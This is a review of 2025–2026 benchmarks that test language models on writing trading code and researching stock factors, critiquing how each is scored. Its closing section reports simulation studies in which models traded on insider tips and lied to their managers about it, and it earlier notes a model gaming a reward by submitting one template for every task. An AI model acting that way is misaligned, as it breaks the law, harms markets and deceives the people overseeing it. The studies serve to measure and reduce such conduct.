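| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 193 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5 | 408,991,461 |

Amazon's Nova Premier produced no program that ran, so it was given the error of the starting values, 133.10, and came fourth of 13. That ranking is defensible, since a program with a larger error is arguably worse than no program. Mistral Large produced a program that ran in every round, but its lowest error was also exactly 133.10, presumably because its program in that round never traded.

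Accuracy also varied greatly between rounds. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was off by 0.002 in its best round of the Microsoft strategy and by 845 on average.

The overall ranking mostly reflects the options strategy, because the models' errors on it are much larger than on the other two. Grok 4 came first overall, although Gemini 3 Pro had smaller errors on two of the three strategies. The published overall errors don't match the averages of the three strategies (for Grok 4, the published figure is 443 and the average is 638), but the top three models are the same either way.

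### BacktestBench: one value within 0.001

Wang and colleagues built the 18,246 items of BacktestBench from code. A generator combines up to four buying rules and four selling rules from a pool of 80, runs the strategy and records the answer. Five language models then each describe the program in words, and the other four check every description. An item stays in the benchmark only if all four rate the description as matching the code and the strategy as sensible. This left 55 percent of the 33,003 original programs.

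The unanimous review seems to work. Volunteers found 97.5 percent of 200 sampled descriptions complete, and experts found that the code matched the trading rules in 98.5 percent. But the review may also have made the benchmark easier, because it is more likely to remove programs that are hard to describe. It kept 60 percent of the programs that compute a metric for one strategy but only 39 percent of those that compare several.

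Each of the 23 tested models worked within AutoBacktest, a system of three agents. The first lists the indicators and metrics in the description, the second writes a database query to fetch the prices, and the third writes and runs the Python code. The system also looks up the exact formula of each indicator. In a separate experiment, these formulas improved results more than a perfect database query did.

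Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67.41 percent. The table compares it with Qwen3-4B, one of the weakest models. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute a metric | 51.67 | 1.77 |
| Pick the best stock | 90.37 | 39.06 |
| Pick the best parameter | 82.46 | 42.54 |
| Pick the best strategy | 89.07 | 48.22 |

The scores for picking an option are less informative than they seem. A question about the best strategy offers only two or three candidates, so Qwen3-4B's 48 percent could be mostly guesswork. A model that overstates every Sharpe ratio by 5 percent would still pick the right stock, but its figures would usually fall outside the 0.001 tolerance in the first task.

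The models had the most trouble with volatilities and Sharpe ratios. GLM-4.7, the best open model, got 54.55 percent of the maximum drawdowns right but only 22.37 percent of the volatilities. Wang and colleagues suspect that some models confuse daily and annual volatility.

### The size of an annualization mistake

Suppose a two-year backtest has 504 daily returns with an average of 0.08 percent and a standard deviation of 1.4 percent, and the risk-free rate is 0.01 percent a day. Then

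annual volatility = √252 × 0.014 = 0.222

Sharpe ratio = √252 × (0.0008 − 0.0001) / 0.014 = 0.79

A model that does not annualize volatility gets 0.014, which is off by 0.208, or about 200 times the tolerance. A model that uses 365 days instead of 252 gets a Sharpe ratio of 0.96, which is off by about 160 times the tolerance.

Some of these failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark, because a model that followed the supplied formulas exactly could lose marks. The trading rules call for annualizing volatility with 252 days, but the volatility formula that AutoBacktest looks up omits this step. The low scores suggest that the reference answers are annualized, since a tolerance of 0.001 would be about 7 percent of a typical unannualized answer and would let small errors pass. Wang and colleagues also mark Gemini 3 Pro wrong for using a particular rolling average in an indicator called the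 Commodity Channel Index, although their own formula seems to prescribe that average.

Other errors were real mistakes in the code. In the cases that Wang and colleagues examined, Gemini's code left the starting capital out of the list of account values, which omitted the first day's return. In the two-year example, if the account held only cash that day, omitting the zero return changes the Sharpe ratio by 0.001, just enough to fail. If the account held a stock that moved by a typical amount, the change is about 0.03. Both changes are negligible to an investor, because a Sharpe ratio measured over two years has a standard error of 0.7. Marking by exact value still gives this mistake a zero, the same score as a reversed trading rule.

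### AlphaQT-Bench and Backtrader-Bench

*ALPHAQT-BENCH* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests single factors instead of whole strategies. For each of the 270 tasks, the model gets one attempt to write a function that turns a stock's prices and trading volumes into a series of daily values.

The benchmark tests for look-ahead bias by running the function once on all the data and once on data that end earlier. The values for the shared days must be identical. For example, a five-day average centered on Wednesday includes Thursday and Friday, so if the data end on Wednesday, the value for Wednesday changes and the function fails. This test needs no reference program. Look-ahead bias affected at most 5 percent of any model's tasks.

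Some models made the opposite mistake and delayed the data by a day to avoid look-ahead bias, even though the task asked for a statistic that includes the current day. This error accounted for around 15 percent of the failures that Luo and colleagues examined for Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3.

A function that passes the look-ahead test must then match expert-checked code. It counts as correct if its values are close to the reference or strongly correlated with it. A factor that is ten times too large has a correlation of 1 and would pass. That is harmless in a strategy that only ranks stocks by the factor, but not in one that buys whenever the factor exceeds a fixed threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 93.7 percent correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 85.6 percent, or 76.4 percent if programs that break the benchmark's ban on loops don't count. In two examples that Luo and colleagues timed,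 loops made the code roughly 600 to 2,000 times slower.

*Backtrader-Bench* (Zhao and Raissi, 2026) tests whether a model can run a backtest and read the result. One program runs a strategy and turns the output into questions with four options, and a second program recomputes the answers. The benchmark can produce new questions for any stock and period, so old answers on the web are of little help. On 30 questions about Apple shares from 2020 to 2024, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 90.0 percent when they could run code. Without code, GPT-5.5 scored 68.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 73.0 percent.

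Apple's stock was a poor choice for measuring how much running code helps. Without code, both models answered all ten easy questions correctly in each of ten runs. These questions ask for figures such as Apple's first closing price in the period, which the models presumably remembered. Running code would probably help more with a less famous stock. On the ten hard questions, Opus 4.7 scored 68 percent without code and 70 percent with it, so nearly all of its gain came from the ten medium questions.

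To make a harder set, Zhao and Raissi had GPT-5.5 write 98 new questions and discarded every one that GPT-5.4 could answer without code, which left 38. The best models answered 60.5 percent of these correctly without code, while five of the 11 models scored 29 percent or less, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Zhao and Raissi did not test any model with code on this set.

### QuantCode-Bench: four gates and a judge

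*QuantCode-Bench* consists of 400 Backtrader tasks, most of them based on descriptions from Reddit, TradingView and Stack Exchange. An easy task is to buy a fund that tracks the S&P 500 on the first trading day of each month and sell it on the last. A hard one is to trade a single stock every minute, with separate conditions for momentum, volume and volatility, and close each position within three minutes.

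A program must pass four checks in order: it must compile, run on historical data, trade at least once, and implement the described strategy, as judged by a language model that reads the code. The third check would catch a program like Mistral Large's in Market-Bench, which apparently never traded. It can also fail a correct program if the strategy's trading conditions never occur in the test data.

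The fourth gate makes it possible to use real, vaguely worded requests, for which several different programs could be correct. When the researchers trained a model with rewards for the first three gates only, it learned to submit the same working template whatever the task. Adding the judge to the reward stopped this.

But the same judge accepted all 175 faulty programs in *MintEval*'s test, 55 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 120 by GPT-5.4-mini. These programs attempted the right strategy but traded differently from the reference on more than a tenth of the steps on which either program was active. The judge did reject all seven programs that belonged to a completely different strategy.

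One fault in such programs is easy to overlook because the code contains a stop-loss with the right percentage. Suppose a strategy buys at $100 and should sell if the price falls 5 percent below the purchase price. The faulty program recalculates the limit every day from the latest closing price. If the stock falls 3 percent a day, the correct program sells on the second day, when the price reaches about $94, but the faulty one never sells, because the price is never 5 percent below the previous close.

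### What each way of marking misses

| Marking method | Wrong programs it can accept | Correct programs it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| One value within 0.001 (BacktestBench) | Different trades that happen to give the same value | The right trades, measured by another convention |
| Average distance from a reference (Market-Bench) | A program that never trades gets a small error if the reference's results barely change | Another sensible reading of a vague rule |
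| Model judge (QuantCode-Bench) | The right rules with a coding fault | None of 188 in MintEval's test |
| Comparison of every step (MintEval) | Faults that have no effect in the test period | Another sensible reading of a vague rule |

The scoring method can change a score considerably. The same 200 programs by Claude Opus 5.5 score 100 percent with the judge, 72.5 percent if a program may differ from the reference on up to a tenth of active steps, and 57.5 percent if every step must match. MintEval's tasks combine several rules for limiting losses, so the gap is probably smaller on simple requests such as the monthly purchase. Some of the differences may also come from ambiguous descriptions.

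A judge can catch programs that ignore the request, but its approval is poor evidence that the trades are right. Comparing the trades requires a reference program, and someone who already has one doesn't need the model to write it. Instead, a trader could work out by hand what the strategy should do on a few difficult days and compare that with the program's trades.

### Ten attempts with error messages

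QuantCode-Bench also has a version that gives the model feedback on its errors and allows up to ten attempts in total. The table shows the percentage of tasks that passed all four gates.

| Model | First attempt | Up to ten attempts | Share of first failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8 | 97.5 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 95.0 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.8 | 83.8 | 68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.2 | 62.7 | 50 |
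| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.8 | 14.2 | 7 |

Strong models quickly fix most of their failures, while the weakest models mostly fail again. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 95.2 percent by the third attempt and gained nothing after the fifth.

Averaging the published results of all 17 models shows which problems remain.

| Outcome | First attempt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge | 48.1% | 75.9% |
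| Rejected by the judge | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Ran but never traded | 17.7% | 6.0% |
| Did not run | 31.2% | 12.2% |

The paper's summary reports a success rate of 81.8 percent after repeated attempts, but this seems to be the share of programs that traded, not the share that the judge accepted.

Crashes and programs without trades became much rarer, while rejections by the judge doubled, mostly because more programs reached it. The share it rejected rose only from about 6 percent to about 7 percent of the programs it read. But for the best models, nearly all the remaining failures are misread descriptions. After ten attempts, every program by Claude Opus 4.6 ran and traded, and its ten failures were all rejections. GPT-5.2-Codex had about 40.

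Backtrader stores prices in special objects, and a program has to add "[0]" to get the current value. Forgetting this caused failures in 13.1 percent of all tasks on the first attempt and 7 percent by the end, a drop of about half. The paper reports that the error became more common, but it compares the 13.1 percent with the error's 28.9 percent share of the tasks that remained unsolved.

Part of the improvement could come from having more attempts, with or without error messages. Market-Bench helps estimate how much, because its attempts are independent. The benchmark's web page, AfterQuery's *Introductory Quantitative Trading*, mentions success rates for one and three attempts without publishing them, but they can be estimated from the paper's totals. The models made 329 attempts and produced a program that ran in 142 of 195 rounds. If the models stopped as soon as a program ran, between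 58 and 66 percent of rounds succeeded at the first attempt and 73 percent within three. The two extra attempts therefore succeeded in 21 to 35 percent of initial failures. On QuantCode-Bench, two extra attempts with error messages succeeded in 37 percent of initial failures on average. The tasks and models differ, and Market-Bench only required these programs to run, so the comparison does not establish how much the messages help.

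### Training a small model on trading code

*QuantCode Model* gives clearer evidence that error messages help, because it ran the models at temperature 0. At that setting, a model that started over would write almost the same program again, so any large gain from further attempts must come from the feedback.

They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in two stages. The model first learned to continue trading code from a GitHub collection of 5 to 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It then learned from about 800 requests paired with programs that the researchers had validated. The table shows the percentage of QuantCode-Bench tasks solved. The first column is for the ordinary test, and the other two are for the version with error messages.

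| Training stage | Single-attempt test | First of ten attempts | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.8 | 22.3 | 47.5 |
| After trading code | 33.0 | 32.3 | 32.5 |
| After the 800 examples | 58.2 | 58.3 | 79.5 |

Before training, feedback more than doubled the model's success rate. After the first stage, the model wrote better first drafts but gained almost nothing from nine more attempts. The researchers think training on raw code, which contains no conversations, weakened the model's ability to follow instructions and use feedback, but they did not test this. Training on the 800 examples restored that ability and improved first drafts much more than training on billions of tokens of code had.

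The small model scored 58.2 percent, close to Gemini 3 Flash's 59.8 percent but well below Claude Opus 4.6. Its training requests came from some of the same websites as the benchmark. The researchers excluded the benchmark's own tasks from the 800 examples but acknowledge that the GitHub code may overlap with the benchmark.

The training also damaged the model's ability to use tools, which QuantCode-Bench does not measure. The specialized model often made formatting errors in tool calls, such as leaving out a closing tag, so the researchers could not run it as an agent on their second test. That test has about 200 tasks that involve fixing real trading software, and GPT-5.4 solved 38.6 percent of them. Further training restored the format, but the specialized model then solved at most 16.3 percent of the tasks, compared with 23.7 percent for the original model.

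## 2026: research projects scored on withheld market data

Tests of strategy code can check a program against a description because someone has already decided what to trade. Several 2026 benchmarks leave that decision to the model, which must devise a factor or strategy and then code it. These tasks have no reference program, so the benchmarks use market returns to score them. This brings back the problems of earlier backtests, above all luck and the model's memory of past market data. The more careful benchmarks withhold one or two years of data until the model has finished its research.

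### Generating, judging and searching for factors

*AlphaBench* (2026) divides the search for factors into three tasks. The model writes a formula from a description such as "mean reversion", judges how good existing factors are, and searches for better ones over several rounds. According to *Paper Review*, a blog summary by Bighead's Algorithm Notes, most models wrote formulas that ran on data for large Chinese stocks, but the formulas matched harder requests less closely. The models did little better than chance at ranking existing factors. A model that can't recognize a good factor has to backtest many ideas, which raises the risk of overfitting.

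*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle less specific requests. It used 633 requests from real sources such as brokers' reports and another 270 constructed at three levels. Level 1 gives complete rules, level 2 leaves out parameters, and level 3 states only a goal. Six models wrote a program for each request five times. The backtest ran the programs on Bitcoin, Ethereum and five American stocks from 2021 through 2025 and charged 0.1 percent per trade. The table shows averages for the constructed requests at temperature 0.

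| Model | Sharpe ratio, level 1 | Sharpe ratio, level 2 | Sharpe ratio, level 3 | Annual return, level 3 | Volatility, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 25.2% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 10.2% | 14.0% |
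| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 9.9% | 14.2% |

With complete rules, all six models get about the same result, as they should. When they have to invent the strategy, Gemini 3 Pro's average Sharpe ratio is more than twice DeepSeek's. But the ratio of average return to average volatility at level 3 is between 0.70 and 0.78 for every model. One explanation is that the cautious models more often write strategies that rarely or never trade. Such a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of zero and lowers the average, even if the model's other strategies are as good as Gemini's. AlphaForgeBench also withholds no data, and the models' training data probably cover much of the test period.

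In *FactorBench*, Wang and Ventre (2026) ran nine automated methods on data from five stock markets for 2017 to 2021, producing 4,914 factors. They used data from 2022 and 2023 to select and combine the factors and withheld 2024 and 2025 for the final test. Three of the methods use language-model agents, all running on the small model Qwen3.8-27B. The others are older techniques such as genetic programming, which mutates and recombines formulas and keeps the best. The older methods' factors performed much better than the agents' in the training years, but most of that advantage was gone by 2022. The agents' factors had less room to decline because their training results were weaker, and they did not end up consistently ahead.

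None of the nine methods clearly beat Alpha101, a published collection of formulas that predates language models. Wang and Ventre measured how strongly each method's combined signal correlated with later returns, then removed the effects of five common traits, including volatility and recent price gains. The correlation fell from 0.025 to 0.001 for R&D-Agent, the best of the language-model methods, but stayed at 0.024, the highest of all, for Alpha101.

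Portfolios that only bought stocks gained 22 to 31 percent a year after costs. Those that also bet against the lowest-ranked stocks, which cancels most of the market's movement, gained 0.3 to 6.5 percent. The higher figures also have some survivorship bias because the lists of companies are fixed. The American list includes GE Vernova, which has traded only since 2024.

### Quant-Arena: five trials and one frozen strategy

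*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tests a model on a complete research project. The model can use daily data and the raw records of orders and trades for 3,042 Chinese stocks. It writes a program that gives every stock a score each day. It can try up to five versions on data from 2022 and 2023, and it sees summary figures and error messages after each trial. It then commits to one version, which the evaluator runs once on data from 2024.

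The evaluator buys the 75 stocks with the highest scores in equal amounts. It trades in lots of 100 shares, charges costs that include each order's effect on the price, and pays nothing on cash.

To score a strategy, the benchmark first converts most of its measures into numbers between 0 and 1:

g(x) = ½ × (1 + x / (c + |x|))

For the excess return, x is the strategy's annualized return minus the market's, and c is 0.3. A strategy that beats the market by 10 percentage points gets ½ × (1 + 0.1/0.4) = 0.625, one that matches it gets 0.5, and one that trails by 10 points gets 0.375. For the Sharpe ratio, c is 1. The results then go into a weighted sum:

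quality = 0.6 × excess return + 0.2 × Sharpe ratio + 0.05 × (sum of four signal measures)

The four signal measures are the Rank IC, its stability over time, the Sharpe ratio of the top tenth of stocks against the bottom tenth, and low turnover. The score for the research period adds a bonus for using varied data, where K is the number of distinct groups of features that influence the strategy:

research score = 90 × quality + 10 × quality × min(K, 32) / 32

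total score = 0.3 × research score + 0.7 × 2024 score

The 2024 score uses the same kinds of measures, but Qian, Jiang and colleagues do not publish how they combine them, so nobody else can recompute it.

### Only one run in 38 beat the market

Nine models ran at every level of reasoning effort they support, for a total of 38 runs. The average Chinese stock in the benchmark gained 17.1 percent in 2024 before costs. Thirteen runs made money, counting one whose gain rounds to zero, but only GPT-6 Sol at medium effort beat the market, by 1.4 points. The abstract considers only each model's highest-scoring run, which for Sol was at a different effort level, so it reports that no model beat the market. The table shows each model's highest-scoring run and Sol's medium-effort run.

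| Model and effort | Total score | Return in 2024 | Rank IC | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 51.3 | 10.7% | 0.101 | 6.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, extra high | 51.1 | 8.6% | 0.053 | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 49.8 | 18.4% | 0.018 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum | 47.6 | 8.4% | 0.026 | 28.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 44.3 | 4.4% | −0.002 | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 43.0 | −2.9% | 0.045 | 33.8% |
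| Claude Sonnet 5.5, maximum | 40.9 | −12.2% | 0.045 | 36.1% |
| GLM-5.3, maximum | 38.9 | −7.8% | 0.046 | 27.8% |
| Kimi K3, low | 38.3 | −8.5% | 0.027 | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, low | 36.5 | −5.7% | −0.009 | 30.3% |

Sol's medium run had the highest 2024 score of all 38 runs but came fourth overall, because 30 percent of the total score depends on the research years, which the model could tune its strategy to. The run's lead over the market is no evidence of skill, because a Sharpe ratio from one year has a standard error of 1 and this return was the best of 38.

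The median run lost about 4 percent, and 25 of the 38 runs ended the year with less than an account that held only cash. OpenAI's three models made money in 12 of their 16 runs, while the other six models made money in one of their 22.

Idle cash explains part of the shortfall, since most runs had on average less than half of their money in stocks. An account with 45 percent in average stocks would have gained about 8 percent, so cash accounts for nearly half of the gap between the median run and the market. The rest comes from trading costs and from buying the wrong stocks.

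### Why ranking skill did not become profit

Most of the strategies ranked stocks somewhat better than chance, but how well they ranked them was almost unrelated to how much they earned. Across the 38 runs, the rank correlation between Rank IC, a measure of ranking accuracy, and return was 0.09.

For example, suppose a strategy ranks five stocks in the order A, B, C, D, E, and the order by actual return is B, C, D, A, E. The Rank IC is 0.4, far higher than that of any run in Quant-Arena. But a portfolio that buys only the strategy's top-ranked stock holds A, which did worse than three of the other four.

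Qian, Jiang and colleagues found this pattern in the best runs of six of the nine models: Opus, Sonnet, Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. They sorted the stocks into ten equal groups by score and measured each group's average return the next day. The second or third group earned the most, and returns fell toward the top group. The portfolio holds the top 2.5 percent of stocks (75 of 3,042), so it buys from the part of the ranking that predicts returns poorly, whereas Rank IC weighs all parts equally.

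These models might have earned more with a portfolio of several hundred stocks. The benchmark fixes the portfolio size, whereas a trader could choose one to suit the signal.

### GPT-6 Astra's cash rule

Astra came first mainly because it stayed out of the market. Its program buys stocks only if the median stock has risen over both the past five and the past twenty trading days, and otherwise holds cash. Astra added this rule in its fourth version, after the trials had shown losses of 12.2 percent for 2022 and 13.6 percent for 2023.

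In early 2024, Chinese stocks fell by about 30 percent and reached their low on February 6. Astra's account bought its first stocks on February 28 and lost at most 1.7 percent in those two months. But the rule kept the account in cash on 75 percent of the year's trading days. The account captured 16 percent of the recovery, compared with 73 percent for Terra, and finished 6.3 points behind the market.

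This was sensible research, since the model fixed a problem that the feedback revealed. It is harder to tell whether the rule works, because 2024 had only one large fall, right at the start. Astra's runs at extra high and maximum effort had such a rule, but the three at lower effort did not. Sol's best run went even further and kept an average of only 5 percent of its money in stocks, so a handful of days probably decided its result.

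### What feedback added

Each model also had to write a strategy in one attempt, without any trials. Across the models' best runs in each setting, feedback raised the average score from 36.5 to 43.6 but raised returns for only four of the nine models. Qian, Jiang and colleagues conclude that iteration improves scores more reliably than returns.

Iteration did better in the full results, where the run with feedback earned more in 26 of the 38 pairs of runs with the same model and effort. The average return was −4.0 percent with feedback and −12.3 percent without it. Most of the improvement in the research years came from repairing a bad first version, and further trials added little. The score for the research years also rose almost twice as much as the 2024 score, so part of what the models learned applied only to 2022 and 2023.

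More reasoning did not reliably help. Six of the nine models did best at a setting below their highest reasoning effort, but each setting was run only once, so some of these differences may be luck.

Letting an agent save its lessons did not reliably help either. In *EverMine*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 long searches for cryptocurrency factors with two models. In half of them, the agent could write reusable skills and research rules for itself. They tested the resulting factors on hidden data from January to June 2026 and found no consistent advantage for the agents that could do this. In 48 further runs, they gave agents with the same history and factors either the accumulated skills or the original ones, and again found no consistent difference.

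### Memory, resubmissions and the operator's own strategy

Quant-Arena withholds 2024 data from the research tools, but its models are recent enough that their training data probably include that year. The paper gives no training cutoffs. Memory of 2024 should help a model, so it can't explain why most runs lost money. It could explain some of Astra's lead, because a model trained on accounts of the fall in early 2024 may choose rules that hold cash. A test that masks names and dates, or one that uses 2026 data, would help show whether it does.

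The public leaderboard accepts new strategies every day and publishes their results, so someone who submits often enough can tune a strategy to the 2024 data without seeing it. The operators keep failed and cancelled runs on record, which at least lets readers count the attempts.

The top entry on that leaderboard is Kepler-1, a proprietary strategy of Einsia AI, the company behind the benchmark. It scored 77.6 and gained 93 percent in 2024. Einsia AI also holds the hidden data, and outsiders can't check how it developed the strategy. Kepler-1's result therefore doesn't show how far the models are from a good human researcher.

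### Report2Alpha-Bench: seven rounds from a broker's report

*Report2Alpha-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and Meng, November 2026) gives the model a better starting point and many more trials. Each of its seven tasks begins with a research report from a Chinese broker, such as one on how prices behave when trading volume surges. In the first round, the model turns the report into factors and adds some variations. It then has six more rounds to improve them, with up to 100 ideas per round. Throughout, it sees backtest results only for 2022 and 2023. A run takes 1.6 to 7.9 hours.

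A fixed rule then selects factors. It drops those with a Sharpe ratio below 3 in the research years and ranks the rest by that ratio. Starting from the top, it accepts a factor only if its daily returns have a correlation below 0.6 with those of every factor already accepted. The scoring program combines the accepted factors into one signal and tests it on data from 2024 and 2025.

Before scoring, the program removes the part of each stock's return that comes from the market, its industry and ten styles such as company size. It then compares the half of the stocks with the higher scores with the average of all stocks. With S as the annualized Sharpe ratio of the daily differences,

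score = 100 × S/6, or 0 if S is below 2 and 100 if S is above 6

The threshold makes some scores sensitive to small differences in S. GPT-6.1 Terra reached an S of 1.93 on one report and received 0 points, while an S of 2.00 would have earned 33.

The table shows average scores over the seven reports. "Report only" applies the fixed rule to the factors from the opening round.

| Model | Report only | Model's own picks | Fixed rule, all rounds |
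|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.0 | 50.5 | 74.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 17.0 | 45.8 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.1 | 24.0 | 35.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.5 | 23.1 | 26.2 |
| Average | 25.4 | 35.9 | 48.4 |

In 19 of 28 runs, S was at least 2. A signal with no predictive value would have about a 0.3 percent chance of reaching that level over two years, so luck can't explain the results. This is much better evidence of skill than any of the trading contests offers. The measure is far less noisy because it covers a whole market of stocks instead of a few and removes the market's swings.

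The extra rounds also helped, since 90 of the 106 accepted factors came from them. Part of the gain may come from having more ideas to choose from, but quantity alone isn't enough. Muse Spark typically proposed the most ideas, about 210 per run, yet gained less than one point over its opening round.

The two GPT models tried more varied ideas. Within a round, the returns of their factors had average correlations of 0.31 and 0.37, compared with 0.62 for DeepSeek and 0.54 for Muse Spark. One report claims that stocks with similar past price charts will behave alike. Working from this report, GPT-6.1 Sol tested versions of the method that each left out one part and found that some parts made no difference. It then dropped the report's explanation, moved to an idea based on intraday prices, and scored 82. DeepSeek kept adjusting its strongest version, and none of its 123 factors reached the threshold.

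The models' own picks scored 12.5 points below the fixed rule's on average. Their instructions were to penalize turnover, which the score does not measure, so this gap does not show that the models choose badly.

Turnover matters a great deal for profit. Zhang, Yang and Meng also simulated portfolios that bought the stocks these factors favored. Before costs, the portfolios beat the index by 6.6 to 10.1 percent a year. After a cost of 0.1 percent per purchase or sale, the figures were between −0.5 and 1.7 percent. A portfolio that replaces 15 percent of its holdings every day pays

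250 × 0.15 × (0.1% + 0.1%) = 7.5 percent a year

which is about the size of the whole advantage. The result is therefore closer to Quant-Arena's than the scores suggest. In both tests, models found signals that predict returns across the market, and little or no profit was left after costs. A firm that already trades on many signals might still use such a factor as one input among others, because it would not have to trade on that factor alone.

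Memory is a bigger concern here than in Quant-Arena because it could have produced the good results. Zhang, Yang and Meng acknowledge that the models may have read later reports on how these factors performed in 2024 and 2025. The choice of reports may also have improved the results, since it was based partly on earlier automated runs whose feedback included 2024. With seven tasks and one run each, the ranking of the models is uncertain. In a task-by-task comparison, only GPT-6.1 Sol and Muse Spark differ significantly from each other.

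### Similar rankings, different portfolios

If many traders use the same few models, they may buy the same stocks. Of Quant-Arena's nine best strategies, eight favored smaller companies and seven favored stocks that were cheap relative to book value. The average correlation between two strategies' rankings was 0.47, but it was 0.94 between the strategies of Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two models from different companies.

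The portfolios overlapped much less. Qian, Jiang and colleagues measured the overlap between two strategies as the number of stocks both selected divided by the number at least one selected. The average was 6.1 percent, or about nine shared stocks out of 75. Two random selections would share about two. Opus and DeepSeek shared about 39. Small differences in scores can change which stocks rank at the very top, so larger portfolios would probably overlap more.

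Models with a similar investing style could still have different returns. Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both favored cheap stocks with steady prices, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.84, but Astra gained 10.7 percent while Sonnet lost 12.2 percent.

In FactorBench, factors from the three language-model methods resembled one another, and the published Alpha101 formulas, more than they resembled factors from older methods. These similarities were small, with typical correlations of 0.04 to 0.09. Factors from different older methods were more alike, with typical correlations of 0.07 to 0.46. All three language-model methods used the same Qwen model, so the comparison can't show whether the pattern is specific to that model or common to language models in general.

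### An audit of factor-mining claims

Benchmarks like these keep a record of every run, including the failures. Research projects that announce newly discovered factors often have no such record, which can make their results misleading. *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining* (He, October 2026) examines the files of one project that had compared a chain of three agents with a team of twenty specialists. The project reported average Sharpe ratios of 2.23 for the chain and 2.43 for the team. But the chain's average covered all 67 factors it had kept, while the team's covered only the best result from each of 20 rounds, so the two averages can't show which design is better.

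The project had also released a catalog of 1,837 factors, all of which had a positive Sharpe ratio on later data because the program that built the catalog had deleted the rest. An older file still contained 2,016 factors, of which 368, or 18 percent, had a negative ratio. One project can't show how common such errors are, but a reader can ask any project how many factors it tested and what it did with the ones that performed poorly.

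He then tested 1,047 of the project's factors on 40 Chinese stocks in 2024 and 2025 and kept every result. Of the 923 factors that produced a usable score, 671 had a positive Rank IC and 252 a negative one, with a median of 0.015. Ranking the same stocks by trading volume alone gave a higher Rank IC of 0.023, as did ranking them by their price change over the previous 20 days. The factors did not all cover the same dates, so the comparison is inexact, but it gives no sign that the agents' search added anything.

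## 2023 to 2026: evidence on misconduct, manipulation and use by trading firms

An illegal trade can raise a model's score on a profit test. A model that buys shares on a secret tip about a takeover will probably make money, and the test records only the return. A program that manipulates the market exactly as the user asked would likewise earn full marks for fidelity. LiveMACE checked orders against position limits, but most ability tests don't look for misconduct. They also give the model genuine data and rarely let agents affect one another's prices, so they can't show what happens when someone plants false news or when hundreds of similar agents trade in one market.

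Researchers have studied misconduct and manipulation by language models mostly in simulations. The results show how models behave under particular conditions, but not how often they would behave that way at a real firm.

### Insider trading under pressure

In 2023, Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio under pressure and gave it an insider tip. According to Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 made the illegal trade more often than not and then usually gave its manager a false explanation. Even the firmest ban on illegal trading did not quite eliminate such trades.

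Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, repeated the simulation with seven open models. The agent sees a public recommendation to hold a stock and a private message about an imminent merger. It decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to the manager, and then answers a direct question about what information it had. No prompt tells the agent to use or hide the tip. The researchers varied the general instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", and the kind of pressure, such as a threat to the firm's survival or a low risk of getting caught. They ran every combination 100 times, both with a single agent and with teams of three, and used another language model to classify the results.

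| Share of all runs | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Still hid it when asked directly | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Dividing the second row by the first shows that single agents that traded on the tip lied about it 88 percent of the time, and teams 91 percent of the time. Teams deceived the manager more often mainly because they made more illegal trades. In one run, Llama-3.1-70B privately decided to deny that it had known about the merger, then told the manager that its algorithms had found strong potential in the stock.

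The division of labor may explain part of the difference. One team member's job is to gather and pass on relevant public and private market signals, which can make the tip look like a normal part of the work. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

Ethical instructions offered little protection. Under a threat to the firm's survival, teams with such instructions kept up the deception in 80 percent of runs. Onyame and colleagues reduced this to 3 percent with further training. They first trained a small model on general examples of honesty, none of which involved trading. A larger model then wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next word toward those of the small model by reducing

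gap = sum over possible words of p × log(p / q)

where p is the larger model's probability for a word and q is the small model's. If the larger model gives "no" a probability of 90 percent and "yes" 10 percent, and the small model has them the other way round, the gap is 1.76. It is zero when the two agree. The method needs access to a model's weights, so a firm that rents a commercial model can't apply it.

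*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested a wider range of misconduct with Econ-SafeBench, a benchmark of 828 cases in five economic scenarios. The pressure to break the rules comes from the user, from other actors, or only from the agent's own performance target. Eight models broke the rules in 8.5 to 40.6 percent of cases, sometimes without any unsafe request. In 30-period simulations, some agents followed the rules at first but began to break them as the pressure to perform grew. The cases are designed to tempt the model, so these percentages do not predict how often models would break rules in ordinary work.

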